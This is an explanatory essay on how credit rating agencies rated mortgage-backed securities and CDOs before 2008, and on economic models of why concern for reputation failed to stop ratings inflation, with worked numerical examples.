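# Credit rating agencies and the failure of reputation to discipline structured-finance ratings

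## How structured-finance ratings are made and paid for

Credit rating agencies are firms that publish letter grades for the credit risk of bonds, meaning the danger that investors will not get their money back. Three of them, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, do most of the world's rating. In the years up to 2007 they gave their highest grade to most of the bonds that Wall Street made out of risky American home loans. Then house prices fell, borrowers stopped paying, and the agencies took many of the grades back. By February 2008 Moody's had downgraded 53.7% of the subprime mortgage bonds it had rated in 2006, according to the SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), a document from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the securities markets. (Subprime loans are, roughly, loans to people with a poor credit record or little proof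 of income.)

The sellers of structured-finance bonds chose the rating agencies and paid them. Everyone in the market knew about this conflict of interest, and the usual defense was that an agency depends on its reputation and would not sacrifice it for a fee. Judging that defense requires knowing what the agencies sold and how much they charged.

### What a rating means

A rating is an opinion about one bond, expressed in a few letters. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for a bond in default. Pluses and minuses bring it to 22 steps, or notches. Moody's scale has 21 notches and writes AAA as Aaa. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade"; anything lower is speculative, or junk.

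The agencies measure slightly different things. S&P grades the probability that a bond will default, while Moody's grades something closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default, but a default would cost holders of one bond 10% of their money and holders of the other 90%. The two are equally risky on S&P's measure, but on Moody's their expected losses are 0.1% and 0.9%. The difference probably matters little for ordinary corporate bonds because data on recoveries are so scarce, as *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2008) notes.

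Moody's and S&P both insisted that a rating meant the same thing for every kind of debt. S&P wrote in 2007 that an AAA company bond and an AAA securitised bond should have the same credit quality. This is hard to check because investment-grade debt rarely defaults. Between 1983 and 2006, an average of 0.073% of the borrowers and bonds that Moody's graded as investment grade defaulted within a year, or about seven in 10,000. If eleven in 10,000 defaulted the next year, the ratings might have been wrong, or it might have been a bad year. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that it is very hard to tell which when the probabilities are this small. An agency could therefore be somewhat too generous for years before anyone could prove it.

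### From risky loans to AAA bonds

Before the crisis, fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues had an AAA rating. The share among structured products was about 60%, according to *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on the agencies. In a typical deal backed by the riskier kinds of home loan, 80–95% was rated AAA, according to *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010).

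Structured finance works in two steps, pooling and tranching. First, a trust, which is a legal shell with no employees, buys thousands of mortgages. It raises the money by selling mortgage-backed securities (MBS), bonds that pass the borrowers' payments on to investors. Pooling makes large losses less likely because thousands of borrowers will rarely all have trouble paying at the same time, unless something affects them all, such as a nationwide fall in house prices.

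The trust then divides its bonds into tranches, which have a fixed order for receiving payments and absorbing losses. The lowest tranche absorbs losses until it is wiped out, then the next one up does, and so on. A tranche's subordination is the share of the deal that ranks below it. Tranching determines who bears the losses but doesn't change their total.

Ashcraft and colleagues use the example of a $1bn pool in which the top $850m of bonds are AAA, so that subordination below AAA is 15%. To fill in the rest, suppose that the remaining $150m consists of a $30m unrated "equity" slice at the very bottom and $120m of "mezzanine" tranches with grades from AA down to BB. Leaving aside any other protection, the losses fall like this:

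| Loss on the pool | Equity slice ($30m) | Mezzanine ($120m) | AAA ($850m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($50m) | loses $30m | loses $20m | loses nothing |
| 15% ($150m) | loses $30m | loses $120m | loses nothing |
| 25% ($250m) | loses $30m | loses $120m | loses $100m |

If the pool loses 15%, every bond below AAA is worthless, and the AAA investors still have all their money but no cushion against further losses. If the pool loses 25%, they lose about 12% of their money. The trust can recover part of a defaulted loan by selling the house. If it recovers half of each defaulted loan, 30% of the pool has to default before the AAA investors lose anything.

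Real deals have many more layers. Ashcraft and Schuermann analyze one from 2006, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which held about $880m of loans from the subprime lender New Century. Its AAA bonds made up 79.35% of the deal. The 20.65% below them included eleven more rated tranches, some of them very thin. The BBB- tranche was 0.8% of the pool, so it would have started to take losses once the pool had lost 3.1% and been wiped out at 3.9%. It paid investors 2.05 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, against 0.24 for the lowest of the AAA tranches. The deal's income could also absorb losses. The borrowers paid 8.30% on average and the trust's costs came to about 6.2%, which left 2.1% a year, the excess spread, to cover losses before any bond took them.

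Banks also bought the lower-rated tranches of deals like this, pooled them and tranched them again to create collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured securities backed by pools of bonds or loans. Agencies based a CDO's rating mainly on the ratings of the bonds in its pool, and the SEC notes that they generally did not examine the underlying mortgages. A generous rating on those bonds therefore carried over into the CDO's rating.

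If an agency accepts 15% subordination for a pool that ought to have 20%, an extra $50m of the $1bn deal is rated AAA. The seller wants this because AAA bonds pay the lowest interest, which makes them the cheapest way to fund the deal.

### How a deal gets its rating

In 2008 the SEC described the rating procedure, which was much the same at all three agencies. The issuer, often an investment bank, sends the agency data on every loan and the structure it wants to sell. An analyst runs the loans through a model, using 40 to 60 characteristics of each, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower documented any income. The model forecasts defaults under stress scenarios of varying severity, and the harshest scenario determines how much subordination an AAA tranche needs. In the SEC's example, 40% of the loans default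 in that scenario and the trust recovers half of each, so the pool loses 20% and the AAA tranche needs 20% subordination.

Suppose the issuer has proposed 18%. The model's output supports only an AA rating for the top tranche, and the analyst tells the issuer. The issuer can accept the AA rating, move 2% of the deal from the senior tranche into a lower one, or replace some of the mortgages. It can also try another agency, a practice known as ratings shopping.

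The analyst may also decide that 18% is enough after all, because the firm collecting the payments is good or because similar pools have done well. The SEC presents this as an ordinary part of the job, and often it must have been. But a wish to please the customer would be hardest to spot in such judgments. An internal S&P email that Ashcraft and colleagues cite from a Senate investigation described the firm's approach to structured finance as "inherently flexible and subjective".

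The analyst then checks the monthly cash flows against the order of payment, reviews the legal documents and recommends a rating for each tranche. A committee whose members did not work on the analysis then votes on the recommendations. The agency tells the issuer the outcome in private, and in most cases the issuer can appeal before the agency publishes the ratings.

Most of an agency's pay depends on that last step. According to the SEC, an agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a break-up fee for work on a deal that went to another agency. The law professor John Coffee, in 2008 testimony to Congress that Jeon and Lovo quote, described two fees, one for explaining the model and indicating the likely rating, and another for delivering the rating if the client still wanted it. These accounts differ on how much a rejected agency was paid, but in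 both the agency earned more if the issuer accepted its rating. Investors never saw the proposed ratings that issuers turned down.

### Why issuers pay

Investors originally paid for ratings. John Moody published the first bond ratings, on American railroads, in 1909 in a manual he sold to investors. The firms that became S&P and Fitch entered the business between 1916 and 1924 and also sold their ratings to investors. Moody's and Fitch began charging issuers in 1970, according to Ashcraft and Schuermann, and S&P followed a few years later, although it had already announced fees for municipal bonds in 1968.

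White (2013) writes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, but he offers two likely reasons. The first is that photocopiers let subscribers cheaply copy rating manuals for friends, which made it hard to charge investors enough. The second is that regulators restricted which bonds banks and insurers could buy, so issuers needed ratings and were willing to pay for them.

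The conflict of interest was plain from the start. An issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the grade it wanted. An agency could also pressure an issuer by threatening to publish an unflattering rating that nobody had asked for. In 1968 the *New York Times* asked an S&P vice president, Brenton Harries, whether the fees might create a conflict, and he said they would not. The agencies' record supported him for a long time. White finds no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to an issuer, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness then. But they became heavily involved in mortgage securities only after 2000, so this record comes mostly from rating a different product.

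### Reputation or regulatory licence

The rules that made issuers need ratings go back to the 1930s. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators later built ratings into their own rules. In 1975 the SEC wanted securities firms to hold more capital against riskier bonds and needed to specify whose ratings would count. It created a category called Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) and immediately included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It admitted only four more over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000. The SEC had no formal criteria for admission until Congress forced it to adopt some in 2006.

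There are two accounts of why anyone pays for a rating. In the older one, a rating is worth money because investors believe it. They know less than issuers about the bonds on offer, so an agency with a reputation for honesty can vouch for the good ones, which then sell at a lower interest rate. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that agencies instead sell a "regulatory licence". A high grade lets banks, insurers and funds hold a bond, or hold it with less capital, so the issuer gets a better price for it. The rating keeps this value even if nobody believes it, as long as the agency keeps its official status.

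Whether reputation can keep an agency strict depends heavily on which account is right. If Partnoy is right, an agency that loses its reputation may lose little income, and the fear of losing that reputation was never much of a restraint.

The evidence for the two views is mixed. Investors bought ratings voluntarily for more than two decades before any rule required them, which is hard to explain unless they found the ratings informative. The licence view predicts that competition will make agencies laxer, since they all sell the same permit, and Jeon and Lovo cite work by Becker and Milbourn showing that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings once Fitch became a serious rival. But competition also reduces the future profits that a good reputation protects, so the reputation view could predict the same result. When S&P began rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best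 had held alone, it applied stricter standards than A.M. Best, which looks more like building a reputation than selling permits. Jeon and Lovo conclude that both views have some truth in them, which seems about right, though it leaves open how much of the agencies' income depended on investors believing their ratings.

### The money, and the agencies' argument

Rating structured products paid better than rating ordinary bonds. S&P's fee for a company bond was usually 3.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount issued, and at most 4.25. For structured products it charged up to 12. On a $1bn deal, the maximum fee was therefore $1.2m, compared with $425,000 for a company bond of the same size. Fitch also charged more for structured products, and Moody's did not publish its prices.

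The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3bn in 2002 to over $6bn in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex products, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. At the peak, structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue. In 2007 Moody's made a net profit of $701m on revenue of $2.26bn, of which $1.78bn came from ratings.

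The agencies argued that inflating ratings for these fees would cost them more than it earned. In March 2008, Ashcraft and Schuermann also listed the agencies' reputation among the things meant to keep the conflict of interest in check, although they counted errors in the ratings among the causes of the crisis. For a single deal, the arithmetic supports the agencies' argument. If Moody's charged about what S&P did, its fee on a $1bn mortgage deal was less than a thousandth of its yearly income from ratings. Suppose that being caught giving one undeserved AAA would cost Moody's only 1% of that income for one year, or about $18m. Cheating for a $1.2m fee would then lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above 7%.

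But an agency sets its standard for a whole class of securities, not deal by deal. If that standard is stricter than its rivals', the agency can lose much of its business in that class. It must then weigh its reputation against a large part of 44% of its revenue, rather than against $1.2m.

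## Why a rating agency builds a good name and then spends it

The agencies' defense assumes that an agency would lose more if investors stopped believing it than it earns now by pleasing issuers. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this with a formal model and concludes that the defense works only for an agency that earns enough of its income from sources other than complex products. In the model, an agency that depends on complex products sometimes inflates its ratings, and it inflates them every time once its reputation is good enough.

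The last part is odd at first sight, since the agency with the best name would seem to have the most to lose.

### A simplified example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency could earn an extra 1 a year by relaxing its standard for one class of bonds. Its good name is worth 20, the present value of the future income it would lose if investors stopped trusting it. Relaxing the standard is profitable if the extra fees exceed the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the name. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2, so the agency does better to stay strict. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is only 0.4, so the agency does better to relax its standard.

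If the agency also has a second business worth 40, such as rating company bonds, which it would lose along with its good name, the expected loss at a 2% chance of exposure is 1.2. Rating honestly is then more profitable again.

One slump in house prices can expose all the inflated ratings in an asset class together, but the agency can lose its reputation only once, however many ratings it has inflated, so it has little reason to stop once it has started. If bonds it overrated last year are still outstanding, the next slump will expose them anyway, and being strict this year will do little to protect its reputation.

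### How the model works

The name's value of 20 in the example is an assumption. Mathis and colleagues instead derived the value from what investors believe about the agency. Lo (2012) later rebuilt their model in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* to add a second agency. The equations below follow Lo's version for a single agency, in simpler notation.

Each period, one issuer arrives with a deal to sell. A share g of all deals are good, and the rest are bad, which for simplicity means that they default. The agency can tell which is which, but investors can't. If the agency rates the deal low, nobody buys it and the agency earns nothing. If the agency rates it high, the deal sells, the agency collects its fee, and investors then learn whether the deal was good.

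The agency is either committed, and always reports truthfully, or opportunistic, and reports whatever earns it the most over time. Investors don't know which kind they face. The agency's reputation, q, is the probability they assign to its being committed. The fee rises with reputation because a high rating raises a deal's price more when investors trust the agency.

An opportunistic agency has no reason to mark down a good deal, so its only real decision is what to do with a bad one. Let x be the probability that it gives a bad deal a high rating. After each deal, investors revise the agency's reputation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

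- **Low rating:** reputation rises to q / (1 − (1 − q)x). A committed agency always refuses a bad deal and an opportunistic one refuses only some of them, so a refusal counts as evidence of commitment. If q and x are both 0.5, reputation rises to 0.67.
- **High rating, no default:** reputation stays at q. Both kinds of agency rate good deals highly, so investors learn nothing about which kind this is.
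- **High rating, then default:** reputation falls to zero, since a committed agency would never have rated the deal highly.

In this model, an agency can improve its reputation only by turning business away, not by giving high ratings that turn out well.

Jeon and Lovo place the model in a line of work that began with Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), which is about insiders and financial gurus. A guru with private information can move a price with a misleading announcement and profit from the move. Honest gurus also make mistakes, so the public can't be sure that a bad forecast was a lie, and a dishonest guru can go on misleading people for a long time. Lo's version leaves out honest mistakes, which affects whether an agency can ever recover its reputation.

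### When honesty pays

Let F be the fee for a high rating that investors fully believe, and let δ be today's value of one dollar received next period. Suppose investors expect the agency to be honest and it is. It then earns F from each good deal and nothing from the bad ones, so the value of its name, V, satisfies

V = gF + δV, which gives V = gF / (1 − δ).

Now a bad deal arrives. If the agency inflates the rating, it earns F today and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, it earns nothing today but keeps its name, which is worth δV. Honesty pays if δV is at least as large as F, and this simplifies to

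δ(1 + g) ≥ 1.

A permanently higher fee increases the gain from cheating and the value of a good name in the same proportion, so the fee doesn't affect whether the agency stays honest. That depends on how patient the agency is, measured by δ, and what share of deals it can honestly charge for. If half of all deals are good, δ has to be at least two-thirds for it to stay honest.

This condition is harder to meet when a period, the time investors need to discover a bad rating, is longer. If they need a month, δ is close to 1 and nearly any agency will rate honestly. If they need a whole credit cycle of seven years and the agency discounts future income at 10% a year, δ is about 0.51, and honesty pays only if at least 95% of deals are good. At a discount rate of 5%, honesty pays if at least 41% are good. The agencies' defense is therefore much weaker for a product whose faults take years to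 appear.

A good name is worth more when other income depends on it. Suppose the agency also earns M each period from simpler ratings, and would lose that too if investors stopped trusting it. The name is then worth (gF + M) / (1 − δ). If g and δ are both one half, the agency stays honest only if M is at least half of F. An honest agency also earns half of F per period, on average, from complex products, so at least half of its income must come from simpler ratings.

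The exact share depends on the invented numbers, but this is how Mathis and colleagues' first result arises. Standards can therefore fall without anyone at the agency becoming greedier. An opportunistic agency can rate honestly while complex products are a small part of its business, then start inflating ratings because that part has grown.

### Spending the name

With the same numbers (g and δ at one half) but without the other income, full honesty is impossible, because the agency would do better by cheating if investors believed every high rating.

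But an opportunistic agency with a middling reputation won't always cheat either. If investors expected it to inflate every bad deal, one low rating would convince them that it was committed to honesty, and they would fully believe its next high rating. The agency would then profit more by rating a bad deal honestly now and inflating a later one. It therefore inflates some bad deals and gives others low ratings, in proportions that make the two equally profitable.

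The balance shifts as reputation improves. The fee for inflating goes up, while another refusal adds less, because reputation can't rise above 1. There is also a ceiling on what a refusal can be worth. An opportunistic agency is always at least willing to inflate, so the value of its name equals what it would earn by inflating every bad deal. With a perfect reputation it would collect F now and keep its name only if the current deal happened to be good:

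V = F + gδV, which gives V = F / (1 − gδ).

With these numbers, V is 1.33F, or 0.67F discounted by one period. If inflating a rating earns the agency more than 0.67F, it does so for every bad deal it sees.

To see where this happens, suppose the fee rises in a straight line from zero, when investors think a highly rated deal is no better than average, to 1, when they are certain it's good.

| Reputation | Fee from inflating a bad deal | Value today of refusing it | Chance that an opportunistic agency inflates it |
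|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 76% |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 100% |

An opportunistic agency with a reputation of 0.5 refuses about a quarter of its bad deals. One refusal lifts its reputation to about 0.81, just past the threshold above which it is certain to inflate the next bad deal.

Investors in the model understand this, so when the agency's reputation is 0.5, they take a high rating to mean a 72% chance that the deal is good, and pay accordingly. They don't overpay on average, but high ratings carry less information than they would if the agency were honest, and investors buy some bad deals.

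After the default, the agency's reputation is zero and its high ratings are worthless. In Lo's version, the agency can't recover because investors know it is opportunistic. An agency can rebuild its name only if investors can believe that the failure was an honest accident.

*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) allows for this by letting some good deals fail. A default then lowers reputation without destroying it, and a strong reputation falls by less. In the paper's main example, half of all deals are good, and 30% of the good ones fail. If we assume for simplicity that an opportunistic agency inflates half of its bad deals, one default lowers a reputation of 0.9 to 0.77 and a reputation of 0.5 to 0.27. Refusing two deals would then raise the second agency's reputation to 0.60.

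Camanho and colleagues solved their model numerically and found that an agency's chance of inflating a rating is U-shaped in its reputation. An agency with a very poor reputation is likely to inflate because it has little future business to protect. It is most careful in the middle, while it is building its reputation. Near the top it becomes lax again, because investors who are almost sure of its honesty will blame a default on bad luck. The agency can then go through cycles, refusing bad deals until its reputation is good, inflating ratings until defaults lower it, and then refusing bad deals again. Mathis and colleagues also gave examples of such cycles.

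The agencies' history looks something like this. White found that they had a reputation for toughness in the 1980s and 1990s, and the generous mortgage ratings came later. But one rise and one fall is weak evidence for a cycle, because the history would look much the same if the agencies had been honest throughout and misunderstood a new product. Mathis and colleagues support their prediction with a rise in the AAA share of subprime deals over eight years, but that evidence is also inconclusive.

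### Why ratings get worse in booms

Reputation can fail even when an agency doesn't lie, because the agency can save money on finding out the truth. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) model an agency that chooses how much to spend on analysts. All its analysts recognise a good investment, but weaker analysts miss more of the bad ones. A bad investment defaults with probability p. Investors trust the agency until an investment it rated highly defaults, after which they never buy on its ratings again.

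If a better analyst catches one more bad investment, the agency gives up the fee on it but avoids a probability p of losing its reputation. Better analysts are therefore worth hiring only if pδV exceeds the fee by enough to cover their extra wages. This is the same comparison as in the simplified example, except that here the agency can put the fee ahead of its reputation without anyone deciding to deceive investors.

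In a boom, p is low because even borrowers who should never have had a loan can often keep paying for a while. An agency that misses bad investments therefore rarely suffers for it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro prove that spending on rating quality falls when p does. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) considers the extreme case in which investors can never check a rating against what happens. No equilibrium then exists in which the agency reveals what it knows, but some chance of checking makes full honesty possible. Elamin thinks this explains why the agencies did well with ordinary bonds and badly with structured finance.

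Fees are also high in a boom. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, a permanently higher fee has an ambiguous effect on rating quality, because it raises both the value of a good name and the temptation to inflate ratings. A temporarily high fee raises the temptation by more. An agency that expects less business later therefore has good reason to inflate ratings during the boom and repair its name afterwards, when it loses less income by being strict. This incentive is weaker if agencies expect the boom to last and stronger if a boom makes a slump more likely.

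Finally, good analysts are scarce in a boom because banks want them too. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite a *New York Times* report that banks such as Goldman Sachs offered million-dollar packages to agency staff at the height of the mortgage boom. In October 2006 an S&P employee complained by email of a "severe understaffing situation", although the firm's revenue showed no sign of trouble. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, so the agencies could presumably have hired more people. On this account, they chose not to because better ratings wouldn't have earned them much.

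The model probably overstates the effect for mortgage bonds because it assumes that a bad investment defaults either in the period in which it was sold or never. Mortgage bonds last for years, so bonds rated in a boom can still default in the next slump, and an agency that looked far enough ahead would take that into account. The agencies may not have looked that far ahead, especially since their executives received part of their pay in stock options, which can reward short-term thinking.

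### Products that nobody has rated before

All these models start with an agency that has a reputation to lose. The legal scholar Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, argues that an agency has no such reputation for a new kind of security, because it can't have a record of rating something that didn't previously exist. An agency that knows it can't rate the new product well therefore has nothing to lose by rating it anyway.

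Hunt's example excludes the usual explanations for bad ratings. Investors pay for the ratings, so issuers have no leverage over the agency, and everyone eventually learns how good the ratings were. A high-quality rating on the new product is worth $1,000 to an investor. A low-quality one costs the investor $500, because it leads them to a worse investment than they would have picked alone. Investors think there is a 75% chance that the agency can rate the product well. A rating is then worth 0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $500 = $625 to them, so it's rational for them to buy it.

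An agency that knows it is incompetent can collect up to $625 per rating until others find out, and perhaps nothing afterwards. If it declined to rate, it would collect nothing now, so it issues the ratings.

Hunt gives several reasons why an agency might rate a product before it has learned to do so properly. If the product can't be sold without a rating, there will be no market to enter later. The agency may be able to learn only by rating actual deals, a rival may establish itself first, and money earned later is worth less.

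Hunt's argument depends on the agency's older business being safe. Moody's has rated the bonds of Johnson & Johnson for nearly a century, and Hunt doubts that investors would think much less of those ratings after learning that Moody's couldn't rate CDOs made from subprime bonds. Early figures from the crisis support this. In the second quarter of 2008, Moody's revenue from structured finance fell 56% from a year earlier, while its revenue from rating American investment-grade companies grew.

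The solution Mathis and colleagues found, in which income from ordinary ratings keeps an agency honest, works only if the agency would lose that income after a scandal elsewhere. If Hunt is right, the agency would keep it. In the simplified example, the other business worth 40 would survive, so the expected loss at a 2% chance of exposure would fall back to 0.4 and inflating ratings would be profitable.

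The two accounts differ over what investors learn from a failure. Mathis and colleagues treat reputation as a belief about honesty, which applies to the whole firm, so if Moody's lied about mortgages, it might also lie about Johnson & Johnson. Hunt treats it as a belief about skill, which can be good for one product and poor for another. Investors in 2008 could have blamed the failures on either dishonesty or a lack of skill with one product, and the agencies had an obvious interest in the second explanation.

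Hunt also argues that even if a scandal somewhat hurt an agency's other ratings business, the new business may be large enough to justify the risk. Moody's revenue from structured finance grew from $172m in 1999 to $891m in 2007, and in 2006 it made up 54% of the firm's ratings income. Hunt takes these figures as evidence of how strong the temptation was. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, the figures also mean that the income meant to keep the agency honest had become the smaller share.

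The argument fits some securities better than others. Agencies had rated tranched mortgage bonds since the 1980s, so they had a record with the basic design, though not with large volumes of subprime loans. CDOs built from subprime bonds are closer to the case Hunt describes.

Making reputation work better wouldn't solve this problem. Hunt proposes that an agency should hand back its profits on a new product if its ratings turn out to be poor, unless it warned investors of this at the start.

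### Assumptions that could fail

Mathis and colleagues consider an agency with no competitors, but S&P and Moody's competed for the same deals. Lo finds that competition makes ratings worse, although Congress passed a law in 2006 partly to encourage it, hoping that ratings would improve. Two agencies undercut each other for the good deals, which are where an honest agency makes its money, so a good name is worth less. The gain from inflating a bad deal's rating stays the same, so agencies inflate more often.

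Camanho and colleagues also find that competition can improve behavior, because agencies with similar reputations may each want to be the market leader. In most of their calculations, this effect is weaker than the harm from having to share the market, although a rival with a very low reputation can make the leading agency slightly more careful. These are numerical results for particular settings, so the exceptions may be more common than they appear. Still, assuming a monopoly seems, if anything, to make the agencies look better than they are.

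Lo's model also assumes that the agency knows exactly which deals are bad, and the effect of this assumption is harder to judge. Real analysts were guessing, and Mariano's *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* shows that concern for reputation can distort ratings when they do. An agency that wants to look accurate but is unsure of its own analysis may prefer the rating most likely to match the outcome. If nearly everyone expects a security to be safe, the agency will then call it safe, even if its own evidence suggests otherwise. In 2005, an agency that cared only about its reputation could have given AAA ratings for this reason. It would have looked much like a corrupt agency from outside, but changing who paid it wouldn't have corrected its ratings.

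In the models with committed and opportunistic agencies, an agency's character is also permanent, which is why investors can learn so much from a long record. But firms change their owners, managers and staff, and Moody's became a separately listed company only in 2000, shortly before the mortgage boom. If character can change, investors should give less weight to what an agency did a decade earlier. The models can't show whether the listing changed how Moody's rated bonds. The basic logic doesn't depend on fixed types, though. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model has none, and reputation still fails to discipline the agency when the chance of exposure is low.

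The most doubtful assumption is probably that punishment follows exposure. In Lo's model and in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's, an agency loses all its business if its highly rated deals default. Something similar happened to the auditor Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron. But Bar-Isaac and Shapiro acknowledge that regulation gave the three large rating agencies a protected position. If agencies sold ratings mainly as what Partnoy calls regulatory licences, an agency's good name would be worth much less than its income, and the chance of exposure would have to be correspondingly higher to keep it honest.

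Bar-Isaac and Shapiro reply that new products may be different, since demand for structured-finance ratings collapsed when the crisis came. But the agencies lost that business because the whole market had stopped, and an agency that had refused every bad deal would have lost it too.

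## Investors who take ratings at face value

In Lo's model, investors know that an agency may be lying, so they pay less for highly rated bonds and don't overpay on average. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, assume instead that some investors believe the rating. An agency can then sell inflated ratings even when every careful investor ignores them.

These trusting investors may be acting sensibly. Bolton and colleagues suggest that they could be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their bonds perform, so checking a rating isn't worth the trouble. A hedge fund has more reason to check.

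### The model step by step

Half of all investments are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability p. Each unit returns R if there is no default and nothing if there is one. A share α of investors are trusting. The rest are sophisticated, which means that they understand the agency's incentives but can't see its evidence. The moves come in this order:

1. The agency announces its fee.
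2. It receives a private signal about the investment, which is correct with probability e, and proposes a good or bad rating. The rating need not match the signal.
3. The issuer sees the proposed rating and either pays to have it published or refuses and pays nothing. It then sets a price.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide whether to buy one unit, two or none.
5. The investment pays out or defaults. After a default, investors find out whether the agency misreported its signal. If it did, it loses ρ, the value of its future business.

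No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that receives a bad signal about an investment earns nothing by reporting it. If it proposes a good rating instead, it collects a fee but loses its reputation, worth ρ, if the investment defaults. Given the bad signal, the investment is bad with probability e, and a bad investment defaults with probability p, so the expected loss is epρ. The agency inflates the rating if the fee is larger than epρ.

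The highest fee it can charge depends on how much the rating helps the issuer. Investors require a return of u on their first unit and a higher return, U, on their second, perhaps because they don't want too much money in one asset. Two quantities then matter:

- V(G) = (1 − (1 − e)p)R − U is the value of a second unit to someone who believes a good rating. The term (1 − e)p is the remaining chance of default, since even an honest agency is sometimes wrong.
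- V(0) = (1 − p/2)R − u is the value of a first unit to someone with no information.

If sophisticated investors know that the agency always inflates, a good rating tells them nothing. Trusting investors still buy two units each at a price of V(G), which brings the issuer 2αV(G). Without a rating, the issuer could have sold one unit to everybody for V(0). The difference is the most it will pay, so the agency inflates when

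2αV(G) − V(0) > epρ.

### A worked example

The values R = 1.25, p = 0.2, e = 0.95, u = 0.99 and U = 1.13 satisfy the paper's assumptions about a single agency. An investor who knows that the investment is bad still wants one unit, because the expected return of 1.00 exceeds the required 0.99. An investor who believes a good rating wants two, because the expected return rises to 1.2375, above the required 1.13. An investor with no information expects 1.125, just short of 1.13, and so wants only one. With these values, V(G) is 0.1075, V(0) is 0.135 and ep is 0.19.

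| Share of trusting investors | Most the issuer will pay for an inflated rating | The agency inflates unless ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0585 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.0155 | 0.08 |
| 60% | nothing | never inflates |

When the share of trusting investors falls from 90% to 70%, the reputation cost needed to keep the agency honest falls by almost three-quarters. Below about 63%, inflating ratings is unprofitable even without a reputation cost.

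The formula simplifies how the bonds are sold, though, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. At a price of 0.1075, sophisticated investors would also want one unit, since they value a first unit at 0.135 even if they ignore the rating. Counting those sales raises the first two thresholds to about 0.36 and 0.25, and inflating ratings can be profitable when as few as 26% of investors trust them.

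### Booms, and where the reputation cost comes from

Bolton and colleagues argue that ratings inflation rises in booms because more investors take ratings on trust when little has gone wrong lately, and because an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed. The first reason raises α, the share of trusting investors, so an inflated rating sells more bonds.

The second is weaker than it looks. A lower default rate reduces the chance of exposure, but it also makes unrated bonds easier to sell, so the issuer will pay less for a rating. In the example, with 90% of investors taking ratings at face value, reducing p from 0.2 to 0.195 lowers the threshold for ρ from 0.308 to 0.302, which makes the agency slightly more likely to be honest.

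A more basic objection is that the model simply assumes a value for ρ, although this should depend on how many investors will be trusting later. Bolton and colleagues reply with a version that has two periods. In the second, the agency has no future to protect, so it inflates and earns 2αV(G) − V(0). If investors catch it inflating in the first period, it loses this income. Let w be the weight of the second period relative to the first, which can be above 1 because it stands for all later business. The agency inflates in the first period if

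w < 1 / (ep).

In the example, it inflates unless the future counts for at least 5.3 times as much as the present.

This explains where ρ comes from, but α no longer appears in the condition. Trusting investors increase the gain from cheating today and the value of being able to cheat tomorrow in the same proportion, much as a permanently higher fee did in the models of the previous section. They make ratings inflation more likely only if there are more of them now than there will be later. If 90% of investors are trusting today and 70% will be in the second period, the future has to count about 20 times as much as the present to keep the agency honest. This result fits a boom that the agency expects to end, which is a narrower claim than the basic model seems to support.

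The reply also gives reputation a strange role, since the agency is honest in the first period only so that it can deceive investors in the second. The models of Lo and of Camanho and colleagues follow competing agencies over many periods, so they are better suited to judging how much a reputation for honesty is worth.

### Why two agencies can be worse than one

A second rating agency can hurt trusting investors even when both agencies report honestly. Suppose each agency is right 95% of the time. They will disagree about 9.5% of deals, and in those cases the issuer can publish only the good rating. A trusting investor who sees that rating thinks the chance of default is 1%, but given both signals it is 10%. The investor therefore buys a second unit that they wouldn't want if they knew about the bad one. With one honest agency, a bad signal leaves the deal unrated, and the same investor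 buys only one unit.

When the two agencies agree that a deal is good, the chance of default falls from 1% to about 0.06%. But investors would have bought two units based on one rating, so the extra information doesn't change what they do.

Bolton and colleagues prove that one honest agency produces more total surplus than two honest ones. Surplus here means the expected return on the units investors buy, minus the return they require, using the true odds rather than what trusting investors believe. With the numbers above and 90% of investors trusting, the model gives:

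| Market | Surplus |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the true quality | 0.195 |
| One honest agency | 0.188 |
| Two honest agencies | 0.187 |
| No agency | 0.135 |
| One or two agencies that always inflate | 0.117 |

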